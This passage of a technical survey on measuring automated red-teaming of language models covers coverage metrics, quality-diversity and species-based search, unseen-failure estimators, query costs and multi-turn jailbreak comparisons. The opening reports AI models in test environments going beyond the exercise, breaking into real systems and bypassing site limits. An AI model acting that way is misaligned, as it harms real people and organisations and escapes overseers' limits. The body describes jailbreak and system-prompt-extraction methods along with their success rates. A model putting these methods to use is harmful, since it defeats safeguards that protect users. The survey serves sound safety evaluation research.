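The risk is considerable even without such a search. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a security exercise in which AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. At that rate, ten independent runs would have a 90% chance of at least one such incident. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in these tests, and Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says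 Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

Simulated tools avoid these effects if the simulation is closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which it wasn't. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet, and it broke into real systems. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases and missed a batch that contained the fourth. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

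## How much of the space of failures a search has covered

An attack or audit can return hundreds of failures that are all variations on one weakness. Coverage is the share of a defined space of failures, or of their total probability, that testing has reached. To calculate it, someone has to divide the space into types, or cells, and the result depends heavily on how they divide it.

The cells might be topics, strategies, kinds of behaviour, conversation paths or combinations of these. Suppose a search finds 40 retractions, and the researchers sort the same 40 in three ways:

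| Partition | Cells | Cells with a failure | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Topic and strategy | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Topic, strategy and turn of the retraction | 300 | 24 | 8% |

Splitting every cell into the same number of smaller cells can lower the share of cells covered but never raise it. With 300 cells, 40 failures can cover at most about 13% of them, however varied the failures are.

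Published partitions differ just as much. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories a search triggered, so six failures can be enough for full coverage. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) sorts single-message attacks into 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six text encodings and six length ranges. Its search filled 36 cells, or 16.7%, but it tried all six strategies, so counting strategies alone would give 100% coverage.

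### Cells searched and cells with failures

Some of Mitra's 36 cells contain only attacks that the target refused. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) separates three figures: the share of cells in which the search tried something, the share in which it found a failure, and the share shown to be safe after a repair. The paper studies models that score the steps of a chain of reasoning, but the distinction applies to any search that uses cells.

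The share of cells a search fills can differ widely from the share in which it finds failures. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) placed single prompts on a grid of 625 cells according to how indirect the request was and how much authority the user claimed. On GPT-5-Mini, the search filled 72% of the cells and found no failures. On Llama 3 8B, it filled 63%, and nearly all of those cells contained a failure. The first result is reassuring and the second is alarming, but the paper counts both as high coverage.

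A high share of repaired cells doesn't limit how bad the worst remaining failure can be, because the search may have missed the worst cell. Shihab and Afrin prove this and illustrate it with an artificial grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew. After they had repaired 96% of the cells, the worst remaining one still had 62% of the original maximum severity. Increasing coverage from 55% to 82% had not reduced the severity of the worst remaining cell.

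A limit on the worst case requires information about distances between attacks:

worst remaining severity ≤ ε + L · r

Here ε is the highest severity among the tested attacks after the repair, r is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one, and L is the most that severity can change per unit of distance. Nobody has a measure of distance between conversations for which L and r are known, so the formula mainly shows how much a percentage of cells leaves out.

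### Success rate and variety of wording

Coverage also differs from success rate. If a tester holds 100 conversations and gets 90 failures, all in one of ten cells, the success rate is 90% and the coverage is 10%. Another tester who gets one failure in each cell in the same number of conversations has a success rate of 10% and coverage of 100%.

Variety of wording is a third quantity. Researchers usually measure it as the average distance between embeddings, which are numerical representations of texts. Forty paraphrases of one trick can be far apart by this measure and still share a cell. Message length also affects the measure. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports that the average distance between an untrained tester's messages was about 0.25 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 for the longest third. A tester that learns only to write longer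 messages would therefore appear less varied.

### Why maximising reward narrows a search

If the reward counts only successes, the best policy always uses the most successful strategy. A strategy that works almost as well adds nothing to the reward, even if it exposes a different weakness. Training also reinforces early differences, because the tester learns from its successes, and more of those come from the strategies it uses more often. If two strategies start with equal shares and each training update raises the odds of choosing the better one by 20%, the tester uses the better one about 99% of the time after 24 updates.

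Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the tester for 24 updates, rewarding only success, while also training the target to resist. Across three runs, the success rate of the tester's first attempts against the original target rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. The spread of its messages for the same goal fell by 37–39%, or by 28–32% after adjusting for length.

In two runs, the spread rose well above its starting level before it narrowed. A drop in variety of wording can also overstate the loss of strategies. Hypothetical framing grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at the end, but in one run it reached only 32%, and three other strategies in that run still had shares of 17–30%. The experiment had no comparison run with a different reward, so it can't show how much of the narrowing the reward caused. It also used only single messages, but EMBER's retraction testers, which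 each settled on one pattern per target, provide similar evidence from conversations.

### Novelty bonuses and archives

One remedy is a novelty bonus, which raises an attack's reward the more it differs from earlier attacks. Suppose the total reward is the success rate plus half the distance from the nearest earlier attack. A near copy with a 90% success rate and a distance of 0.1 scores 0.95, while a new approach with a 60% success rate and a distance of 0.9 scores 1.05. The bonus works only as well as the distance measure. If distance is based on wording, the tester can earn the bonus by paraphrasing earlier attacks.

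Quality-diversity search instead keeps an archive with the best example found in each cell. The usual algorithm, MAP-Elites, repeats these steps:

1. Pick an attack from the archive and change it.
2. Send the new attack to the target and have the judge score the reply.
3. Work out which cell the new attack belongs to.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the attack already there.

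The search compares attacks only within the same grid cell, so it keeps a weak attack in a rare cell even when another cell contains a much stronger one. Rainbow Teaming applied this method to language models in 2024, using single prompts and a grid of risk categories and attack styles.

*EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to conversations. The program stores plans instead of prompts. A plan has several phases, each with an objective and a limit on turns, and a language model improvises the messages. Between generations, another model revises plans after reading the transcripts, combines phases from two plans, or invents new plans.

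Qiao and colleagues kept the risk categories as cells but dropped the fixed list of styles, because they considered conversational styles too continuous to divide into categories. Each cell holds several plans. To enter a full cell, a plan has to differ from its nearest neighbours or outperform them, so near copies of a successful plan tend to drop out. Performance includes the most severe reply at any turn, so the search can still use a conversation that got partial compliance and then a refusal. However, the program measures differences between descriptions of the plans, and two plans with different descriptions may exploit the same weakness.

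On 159 HarmBench behaviours, EvoFlint averaged a 72.1% success rate across four models, compared with 44.0% for X-Teaming. An archive built for variety can therefore also achieve a high success rate, at least when it evolves over many generations.

### Species instead of a grid

A search can also avoid a fixed grid by grouping attacks by similarity as it proceeds. Each group, or species, supplies parents for new attacks, which is meant to stop one successful family from dominating the search. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, tested this in November with two measures of similarity and two grouping rules.

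One measure was the distance between embeddings, and the other used a language model's estimate of whether two prompts imply each other. The leader rule adds a prompt to a species if the prompt is close enough to that species' best member. The chain rule adds a prompt if it is close to members in a dense part of the species, so two very different prompts can end up in the same species through a series of intermediate ones.

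Each of the ten runs per combination had 2,000 evaluations. Llama 3.1 8B wrote both the prompts and the replies, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored the replies from 0 to 1. These are the medians:

| Similarity measure | Grouping rule | Species at the end | Average score of the top 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chain | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
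| Implication | Chain | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | – | – | 0.60 |

The chain rule had the higher median score with both measures, but the runs varied so much that its advantage could be due to chance. Variety among the top 50 prompts fell during the search in every version, and neither grouping rule consistently slowed the fall.

The number of species ranged from 2 to 89 with the same target and budget, so it reflects the grouping method more than the target's weaknesses. On an earlier collection of 3,139 prompts, the combination of implication and chains put 80.6% of grouped prompts in a species dominated by another topic, compared with 1.7% for embeddings and chains. Among prompts that scored above 0.9, the 21 species from embeddings and chains covered 20 topics, while the 70 ungrouped prompts from implication and chains covered only seven, and nearly half of those prompts came from a single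 starting prompt. Shelar and Desell recommend reporting topic coverage, variety and scores separately. They evolved single prompts, and conversations would be harder to group because similar openings can lead to different failures.

### Estimating what is unseen

An archive can't show how many types of failure the search missed. Biologists have the same problem with species. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) recounts how a naturalist trapping butterflies in Malaya caught 118 species only once and 74 only twice, and asked how many new species he would catch in another two years. A large number of species caught only once suggests that many others haven't been caught yet.

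The Good-Turing estimate makes this precise. If n is the number of failures found and f1 is the number of types that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next failure is of a new type is about

f1 / n

To see why, we can remove each of the n failures in turn and check whether its type appears among the others. It doesn't for the f1 failures whose type was seen only once, so a share f1/n of the failures would have been new types if they had come last. With 12 such failures among 200, the estimate is 12/200 = 6%. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) gives a limit on the estimate's average error across samples, which is one percentage point for 200 failures. In any one sample, chance can easily shift the estimate by two or three points.

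The 6% is the chance per failure. If the 200 failures came from 4,000 conversations, the chance that the next conversation reveals a new type is 12/4,000 = 0.3%.

A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number of types instead. It also uses f2, the number of types seen exactly twice:

total types ≥ types seen + f1² / (2 · f2)

If the search found 30 types of failure, 12 of them once and six twice, the estimated total is 30 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 42. If every type turns up λ times on average, the numbers of types seen zero, one and two times are in the proportion 1 : λ : λ²/2. The number unseen is therefore f1²/(2·f2), where f1 and f2 are the numbers of types seen once and twice. When some types are rarer than others, more remain unseen, so 42 is an estimated minimum. The estimate is also sensitive to small counts, and would be 54 if three types had been seen twice instead of six.

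The two estimates correspond to the two definitions of coverage. This search has covered about 94% of the probability of failure but at most about 71% of the types (30 of 42). Both figures depend on how the researchers group failures into types. If they treat every failure as its own type, f1 equals n and the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen probability is 100%.

Software engineers use these estimates to decide when to stop testing. In an example from *STADS* (2018), a program sent random inputs to another program and recorded the path each input took through its code. After twelve hours, the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million, and after a day it had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

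### Blind-spot mass

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, April 2026) brought this approach to machine learning. Blind-spot mass is the total probability of states that appear fewer than τ times in the data. With τ = 1, it is the probability of states that never appear. A higher τ is useful when one example isn't enough, as in red teaming, where a single clean conversation gives little information about a cell.

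Pal and colleagues tested the idea on data from wearable motion sensors. When they defined states by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement as well as the type of activity, the number of observed states grew from 14 to 78, and the blind-spot mass also grew. With an even finer partition and τ = 5, the blind-spot mass reached 95%. It was also 95% for a set of 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

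The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because any small dataset gives a high figure if it is partitioned finely enough. Pal and colleagues also took each state's share of the data as its probability instead of using Good-Turing, so unseen states got a probability of zero. The 95% is therefore the share of examples that belonged to states with fewer than five examples, and it doesn't account for states missing from the data.

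### Why adaptive search breaks the estimates

Good-Turing and Chao's formula assume that every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution. An adaptive tester changes the distribution by acting on what it finds, so the estimates can be too high or too low.

In the retraction example, suppose users take the eight paths equally often and each path leads to its own type of failure. D-D-C then accounts for 68% of users' failures and the other seven paths for 32%. A tester that always uses D-D-C might collect 200 failures, all of one type. No type occurs exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 0%, although 32% of users' failures are of types the tester hasn't seen. Another tester stops using a path as soon as the path produces a failure. After eight failures, this tester has seen every type once, and the estimate is 100% although the true share is zero.

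Software testing has the same difficulty when a program uses earlier results to choose new inputs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the search uses what it has found, so earlier results don't reliably predict later ones. They proposed new estimators to address this, but Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues still say that adaptive bias prevents accurate estimates of the maximum coverage such a search could reach.

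A tester can adapt each message to the last reply and still produce independent conversations, as long as it follows a fixed policy, starts every conversation fresh and draws its goals at random. The estimate then applies to the failures this tester would find, which may differ from those users encounter.

### Keeping a random share of the budget

A tester that adapts between conversations can reserve some of its tests for random draws from the population of interest. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine the adaptive and random results by weighting each one by P/Q, where P is the probability of that test in the population and Q is the probability with which the tester chose it. If at least one test in five is a random draw, no weight can exceed 5.

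Suppose a tester in the retraction example has 1,000 conversations, and picks a random path one time in five and D-D-C otherwise:

| Plan | Expected failures | Expected types found, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always D-D-C | 300 | 1.0 |
| One in five random | 251 | 3.8 |
| All random | 55 | 7.4 |

With the random share, the tester finds about a sixth fewer failures but nearly four times as many types. The tester can also estimate how often failures occur outside D-D-C. The tester chooses D-D-C 82.5% of the time, so those results get a weight of 0.125/0.825 = 0.15, while each of the other paths gets a weight of 0.125/0.025 = 5. On average, the weighted results give the correct rate of failures other than the D-D-C one, which is 1.75% of users' conversations.

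With 200 random conversations, that estimate has a standard error of 0.93 percentage points, with or without the 800 adaptive ones. If all 1,000 were random, it would be 0.41 points. The adaptive conversations still help if they find new failure types, because those types no longer count as unseen when they appear in the random conversations.

Estimating how many types of failure remain unfound is harder when failures are rare. If 1% of users' conversations fail, a random sample of 200 will contain about two failures, which is too few. The method also requires P and Q. A developer can draw tasks from usage records, but nobody knows how often real users would write a particular message that a language model invented.

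Li and colleagues prove that the weighting works with adaptive choices, but their experiments sampled tasks uniformly. The population was about 5,000 real coding sessions, with failures sorted into 538 types. The chance that the next session would contain an unseen type of failure started at around 15% and fell slowly. On average, their method needed 3,045 sessions to confirm that the chance was below 10%. So even random testing can take thousands of sessions to support a modest claim about unseen failures.

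### Coverage by method

The most direct comparison comes from Munshi and colleagues, who gave several methods 15,000 queries each on the same 625-cell grid. PAIR has a language model revise a prompt repeatedly after reading the replies, and TAP adds a search tree with pruning. The table gives the number of cells each method filled, followed by the number with a failure:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | GPT-OSS 20B |
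|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 394 / 370 | 227 / 146 |
| PAIR | 384 / 291 | 395 / 73 |
| TAP | 261 / 255 | 160 / 68 |
| Random search | 33 / 30 | 5 / 3 |

MAP-Elites found failures in the most cells on both models, although PAIR searched far more of the grid on GPT-OSS. Tree search ranked third on each model, both in cells searched and in cells with failures, which is consistent with pruning concentrating a search on its best branches.

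However, the grid favours MAP-Elites, because half of the changes that method made were meant to move a prompt along one of the grid's two axes. The data also have problems. Random search filled 33 cells on one model and 5 on the other, even though a prompt's cell doesn't depend on the target. For another method, GCG, the paper reports failures in 173 cells on Llama but coverage of only 45, which is impossible. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for the exact ranking, and it covers only single prompts.

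A bandit can cover only the options on its list, and it tries most of them less often as it learns. In the Adaptive Instruction Composition experiments, the more exploitative bandit had nearly three times as many successes as the more exploratory one but used fewer distinct queries. CART's Thompson sampling tries every risk category at least once, but this doesn't guarantee that it finds the failures in each category.

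Tava's experiment and EMBER both suggest that trained policies narrow their search when the reward counts only success. Neither measured coverage on a shared grid, so they can't show whether a trained policy covers less than a tree search with the same budget.

The evidence on computerized adaptive testing concerns how accurately a short test reproduces the result of a long one. A short test has limited coverage, since ten items can reach at most ten cells, and the most informative items may all come from one topic. A test designer could require a minimum number of items from each topic, but the result would be somewhat less precise.

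## How many queries a failure costs, and whether extra turns help

For a tester who wants failures, the simplest measure of a search's efficiency is the total number of queries divided by the number of failures found. The total has to include queries on goals where the search found nothing. If a tester succeeds on one goal after ten queries and gives up on nine others after 100 queries each, the average over successful goals is ten queries, but the search used 910 queries to find one failure.

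### What to count

Most comparisons count queries to the target. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this unit because every attack has to query the target, companies limit and monitor those queries, and anyone can count them even when the model is closed. Its total includes refusals, blocked replies and warm-up queries.

A count of queries to the target excludes the work an attack does between them. ReNeLLM, one of the attacks tested, uses a language model to rewrite each request, sometimes repeatedly, before sending it to the target. With a limit of 20 queries per request, it averaged 18.7 calls to the tester's model. TAP, the tree search, averaged 49.6, while Best-of-N, which varies the request at random, made none.

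Different kinds of model calls can be compared by their price. Shen and colleagues estimate that AMT-X cost 6.7 cents per attack in one run, about 4.6 cents for the target and 2.0 for the tester's model. Their estimate doesn't list judge calls, although AMT-X also uses a model to score the conversation.

Human time is harder to convert into queries. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), instructions limit human testers mainly by time, from 30 minutes to two weeks, and programs by the number of prompts, iterations or queries. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports both time and turns for an experiment with human testers. Twenty participants had 45 minutes each, and 52 of their 82 attempts succeeded. Attempts averaged 6.7 turns, so each success took about 17 minutes and 11 queries.

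Finding a failure also takes a different amount of effort from using it. A search may need thousands of queries to find a conversation that anyone could then repeat in two messages. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo, 2024) measures the user's effort by the length of the user's messages and by their complexity, estimated from how improbable they are under a language model. In one of the paper's illustrations, a scrambled string was a quarter as long as an ordinary two-message conversation but slightly more complex.

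Stopping rules also affect the number of queries. In the comparison in *TRACE* (2026), Crescendo and X-Teaming make three attempts at every goal, even if the first succeeds, while Foot-in-the-Door stops at its first success. If each attempt independently succeeds half the time and both rules allow up to three, both succeed on 87.5% of goals, but always making three attempts uses 3 per goal, while stopping at the first success uses 1.75 on average.

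### Spreading the cost of training

A trained policy uses most of its queries before the test begins. If training takes T queries, and the tester then spends q queries on each of G goals and breaks a share s of them, then

cost per failure = (T/G + q) / s

Suppose training takes 45,000 queries, after which the policy breaks 80% of goals with 5 queries each. A tree search with no training breaks 90% with 50 queries each. The queries per failure are:

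| Goals | Trained policy | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 569 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 56 |

The trained policy uses fewer queries overall after about 1,140 goals, and several targets can share the same training. DialTree's training used up to 1.7 million replies from a small model, or about 700 for each combination of its 200 test goals and twelve targets. Counting those replies as equal to GPT-4o queries would overstate the resources used, so training queries are best reported on a separate line.

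The training can be shared across more targets if the policy transfers well. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, trained multi-turn testers with reinforcement learning. On Llama 3.1 8B, the tester trained against that model achieved 79.7% of HarmBench goals, while the one trained against gpt-oss-20b achieved only 56.0%.

### Attempts until the first failure

Two searches can have the same success rate even though one found most of its failures on the first attempt and the other needed ten attempts. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, describes this difference. A goal's "survival time" is the number of attempts until the first failure. If the budget runs out first, the tester knows only that a failure would have taken more attempts, and statisticians call the run censored.

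The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses each censored run for as long as it lasted. Let n_k be the number of goals still under test at attempt k, and d_k the number that break at that attempt. The estimated chance that a goal survives k attempts is

S(k) = (1 − d_1/n_1) × (1 − d_2/n_2) × … × (1 − d_k/n_k)

Here is an invented search on ten goals:

| Attempt | Goals under test | Broken | Cut off afterwards | Survival | Share broken so far |
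|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 80% × 6/8 = 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 60% × 3/4 = 45% | 55% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 45% × 2/3 = 30% | 70% |

The attacks succeeded on six of the ten goals, but 60% underestimates the success rate with four attempts, because two goals got only two attempts. Excluding those two goals gives 6/8 = 75%, but this leaves out the two failed attempts on each. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which counts those attempts, is 70%.

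The survival column also gives the average number of attempts per goal, which is 1 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.45 = 2.85 with a limit of four. That is about 4.1 attempts per failure. The six successful runs alone average 2.2 attempts.

The estimate assumes that runs are cut off for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the goal. If the tester abandons goals that look hopeless, the estimated share of broken goals will be too high.

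### Survival curves for agents

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, February 2026) applied this method to agents that can use tools. In its program, STING, a language model invents a persona and divides a harmful task into phases. The tester works through the phases in conversation with the agent. One judge looks for refusals and another checks whether each phase is complete, and the tester retries or moves on accordingly. The attack succeeds when the agent has completed every phase.

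The researchers used 44 tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, in four wordings each, for a total of 176 prompts. For each prompt, the tester tried up to ten strategies of up to ten turns and stopped at the first success. The table shows the AgentHarm score, which measures how much of the task the agent carried out, and the share of prompts broken within ten strategies:

| Target | Score, one plain prompt | Score, up to 5 strategies | Score, up to 10 strategies | Prompts broken |
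|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 29% |

The second five strategies added only 3–5 points to each score. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports similar diminishing returns on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, where doubling the attempts from ten to twenty helped little. More resistant models needed more attempts.

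Talokar and colleagues summarise each curve by adding up the share of prompts broken after each strategy. In the invented example, the sum is 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.55 + 0.70 = 1.85, and would be higher if the same failures had come earlier. Because they cut off every unsuccessful run at the same limit, their Kaplan-Meier curve is the share of prompts broken so far. The Kaplan-Meier method makes more difference when unsuccessful runs are cut off at different points.

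The curves count strategies rather than queries. One strategy can take up to ten turns, so two targets with the same curve may require different numbers of queries.

The researchers also used survival analysis to estimate each language's effect on the hazard, which is the chance that the next strategy succeeds given that all earlier ones failed. Of 18 comparisons with English, five showed a clear difference, when chance alone would produce about one. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to break in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, and Qwen3-Next was harder to break in Hindi and Telugu.

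### A lower bound from information

Survival curves describe the searches that people have run. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, published in October 2025, ask how few queries any search could need. They treat an attack as an attempt to work out an unknown property of the target, such as the text of its hidden system prompt. Each reply gives some information about that property, measured in bits. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. If no message yields more than I bits on average, and the tester accepts a chance ε of being wrong, their bound on the number of queries is

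N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

For ε = 0.01, log₂(100) is 6.64. The tester therefore needs at least 133 queries at 0.05 bits per query, and at least 13 at 0.5 bits. Greater certainty takes relatively few extra queries, since halving ε at 0.05 bits per query adds only 20.

The bound holds for adaptive testers, but it assumes that the property stays fixed and that each reply depends only on the current input, the property and fresh randomness. The derivation also requires the property to have many possible values, at least about 211 equally likely ones for ε = 0.01. A hidden system prompt easily meets this condition.

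Kaneko and Baldwin also apply the formula to yes-or-no properties, but it isn't a strict limit there. Suppose each reply has a 5% chance of revealing the answer and otherwise reveals nothing, so I = 0.05. After 77 queries, the chance that no reply has revealed the answer is 1.9%. A guess would then be right half the time, so the total chance of error is just under 1%, with far fewer queries than the formula's 133.

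The experiments used seven target models and a limit of 2,000 queries. The attacks extracted system prompts, jailbroke models, and recovered text that the researchers had tried to remove from the models. An attack took about a thousand queries when the tester saw only the reply. Adding the probabilities of the reply's tokens cut this to about a hundred, and showing the model's reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

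If N is proportional to 1/I, a plot of log N against log I has a slope of −1. For adaptive attacks, each model's average slope was between −0.97 and −1.03, and no measured count fell below the bound. For attacks that only paraphrased a fixed request, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26.

These results are good evidence that adaptive attacks need fewer queries in proportion to the information they receive. They don't test the predicted effect of ε, because a slope can't show it. Kaneko and Baldwin also had to train a network on replies and outcomes to estimate I. A tester with a new target won't know I in advance, so the formula is more useful for deciding what a model should reveal than for planning how many queries to run.

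### Longer conversations or more attempts

With a fixed number of queries, a tester can hold a few long conversations or make many short attempts. Suppose one message works with probability p_1, a conversation of T turns works with probability p_T, and attempts are independent. The conversation is the better use of T queries if

p_T > 1 − (1 − p_1)^T

In the retraction example, D-D-C works 30% of the time and takes three queries. Three separate messages would match that rate only if each worked 11% of the time. If a single false citation works 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of three tries works is 5.9%.

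Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025), in *AutoAdv*, report a large advantage for longer conversations. Their tester rewrites a harmful request and writes a follow-up after each unsuccessful reply. On Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded 86% of the time with up to five turns and 35% with one. But the one-turn version used only one query. Five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance, would succeed 88% of the time, slightly more than the five-turn conversation. That figure would be lower if some goals were harder than others, so the experiment doesn't show which use of five queries is better.

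In MultiBreak (May 2026), Song and colleagues compared their scripted conversations with single prompts written for the same harmful goals. With one trial each, the conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single prompts succeeded least often, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

This comparison is also biased towards conversations. A six-turn script uses six queries, while a single prompt uses one, and Song and colleagues had kept only scripts that worked on other models. A different program wrote the single prompts. Choosing the categories where single prompts did worst exaggerates the gain further, because some of those low scores are due to chance.

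In the same study, repeated trials raised success rates on GPT-4.1-mini. MultiBreak's scripts succeeded in 80.4% of cases in one trial and 93.2% within ten. For an older set called RedQueen, the rate rose from 58.2% to 93.0%.

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, tested the opposite change. They took 537 successful jailbreak conversations written by people and put all the user's messages from each one into a single prompt, without the model's replies. They tried three fixed formats and called the method M2S, for "multi-turn to single-turn":

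| Target | Original conversation | Range across formats | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |

The last column compares three attempts with M2S to one with the original conversation. When only one format was used at a time, condensing raised the success rate in six of the twelve combinations and lowered it in the other six. A single prompt therefore did about as well as the conversation, with 60% fewer tokens and one query instead of several.

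The judging may have slightly favored the condensed prompts, because the judge read only the last reply in an original conversation, while the reply to a condensed prompt answered all the questions at once.

*Not All Turns Matter* compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same goals, but not with equal numbers of queries. He and colleagues limited each multi-turn attempt to five turns, and the query budgets of the other attacks ranged from about the same as their trained policy's to much larger. The success rates on HarmBench were:

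| Attack | Type | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Single-turn | 34.6% | 35.2% | 3.1% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Single-turn | 71.1% | 46.5% | 3.8% |
| Crescendo | Multi-turn | 64.2% | 22.6% | 10.7% |
| ActorBreaker | Multi-turn | 34.6% | 29.6% | 40.9% |
| X-Teaming | Multi-turn | 46.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| Trained policy | Multi-turn | 87.8% | 79.7% | 82.8% |

On Qwen and Llama, AutoDAN-Turbo beat all three untrained multi-turn attacks. On gpt-oss-20b, the single-turn attacks almost never worked, while two of the multi-turn attacks succeeded on more than a third of the goals. So whether extra turns are worth using seems to depend on the target. The attacks also differ in their query budgets and in how they write messages, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the extra turns.

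### Context, feedback and repetition

Three things could explain why longer conversations succeed more often. Earlier messages may change how the target responds, the target's replies may help the tester write better messages, or the extra turns may simply give the tester more attempts.

To test the effect of context, He and colleagues removed one earlier turn at a time from successful conversations and sent the same final message again. The attack then failed in 47.1% of cases, which suggests that many earlier turns mattered. However, they didn't report a control that resampled the final reply with every turn kept. If the final message works 70% of the time with the full conversation, 30% of the control runs would fail by chance.

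The M2S results show that the target often doesn't need to have answered the user's earlier messages one by one. They don't show that context is irrelevant, since the condensed prompt still contains all of those messages. MultiBreak's scripts are also evidence that context has an effect, because every message is fixed in advance, so feedback can't explain their success.

Feedback may still have been essential to the conversations that Ha and colleagues condensed, because human testers wrote them in response to a model's replies. The *Fair ASR* experiments allow a rough comparison of feedback with blind repetition in single-turn attacks. PAIR revises its prompt based on each reply, whereas Best-of-N does not use the content of the replies. With up to 100 queries per goal, Best-of-N succeeded on 81.3% of goals on average across five models, and PAIR succeeded on 60.8%. On GPT-4o, however, PAIR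 did better, with 78.5% against 54.5% for Best-of-N. A seven-billion-parameter model wrote PAIR's prompts, and a stronger one might make better use of the feedback.

Extra attempts alone could account for AutoAdv's gain, and Zhang and colleagues give the same warning about multi-turn attacks in general. The warning also applies to STING, which had up to 100 queries and kept the highest score from any strategy, while the plain prompt had only one query.

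An experiment could separate the three explanations by giving four testers the same number of queries:

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresh context each time** | Repeated single messages | Single messages revised after each reply |
| **One continuing conversation** | Scripted conversation | Adaptive conversation |

Comparing the columns would measure the effect of feedback, and comparing the rows would measure the effect of context. Repeated single messages would show how much repeated attempts achieve on their own. All four testers would need the same language model and the same judge. None of these studies ran all four.

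### Bandits, trees, trained policies and adaptive tests

*Fair ASR* provides the most direct comparison of search methods under equal query limits, though only for single-turn attacks. GPTFuzzer uses the UCB rule to choose which earlier prompt to vary next. These averages cover 200 HarmBench goals on each of five models, with at most 100 queries per goal. The last column divides all queries, including those on unbroken goals, by the number of goals broken:

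| Attack | How it searches | Goals broken | Queries per goal | Queries per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Model rewrites the request | 98.7% | 3.9 | 4 |
| Best-of-N | Random variations | 81.3% | 42.5 | 52 |
| TAP | Tree with pruning | 70.3% | 40.3 | 57 |
| PAIR | Revision after each reply | 60.8% | 47.8 | 79 |
| GPTFuzzer | Bandit over earlier prompts | 43.7% | 62.4 | 143 |

TAP's tree search needed far fewer queries per failure than GPTFuzzer's bandit, but no fewer than random variation. ReNeLLM's large lead suggests that the way an attack rewrites a request can matter more than the rule for choosing the next attempt. TAP and GPTFuzzer also write different kinds of prompt, so GPTFuzzer's poor result is weak evidence about bandits in general.

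Which attack succeeds more often depends on the query budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five queries, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. On five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, TAP broke 39.2% of goals within 20 queries and Best-of-N broke 18.0%. TAP's tree search may therefore be worth its extra tester calls when queries are limited.

A bandit needs no training and improves as it moves from goal to goal, as Thompson sampling did in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling*.

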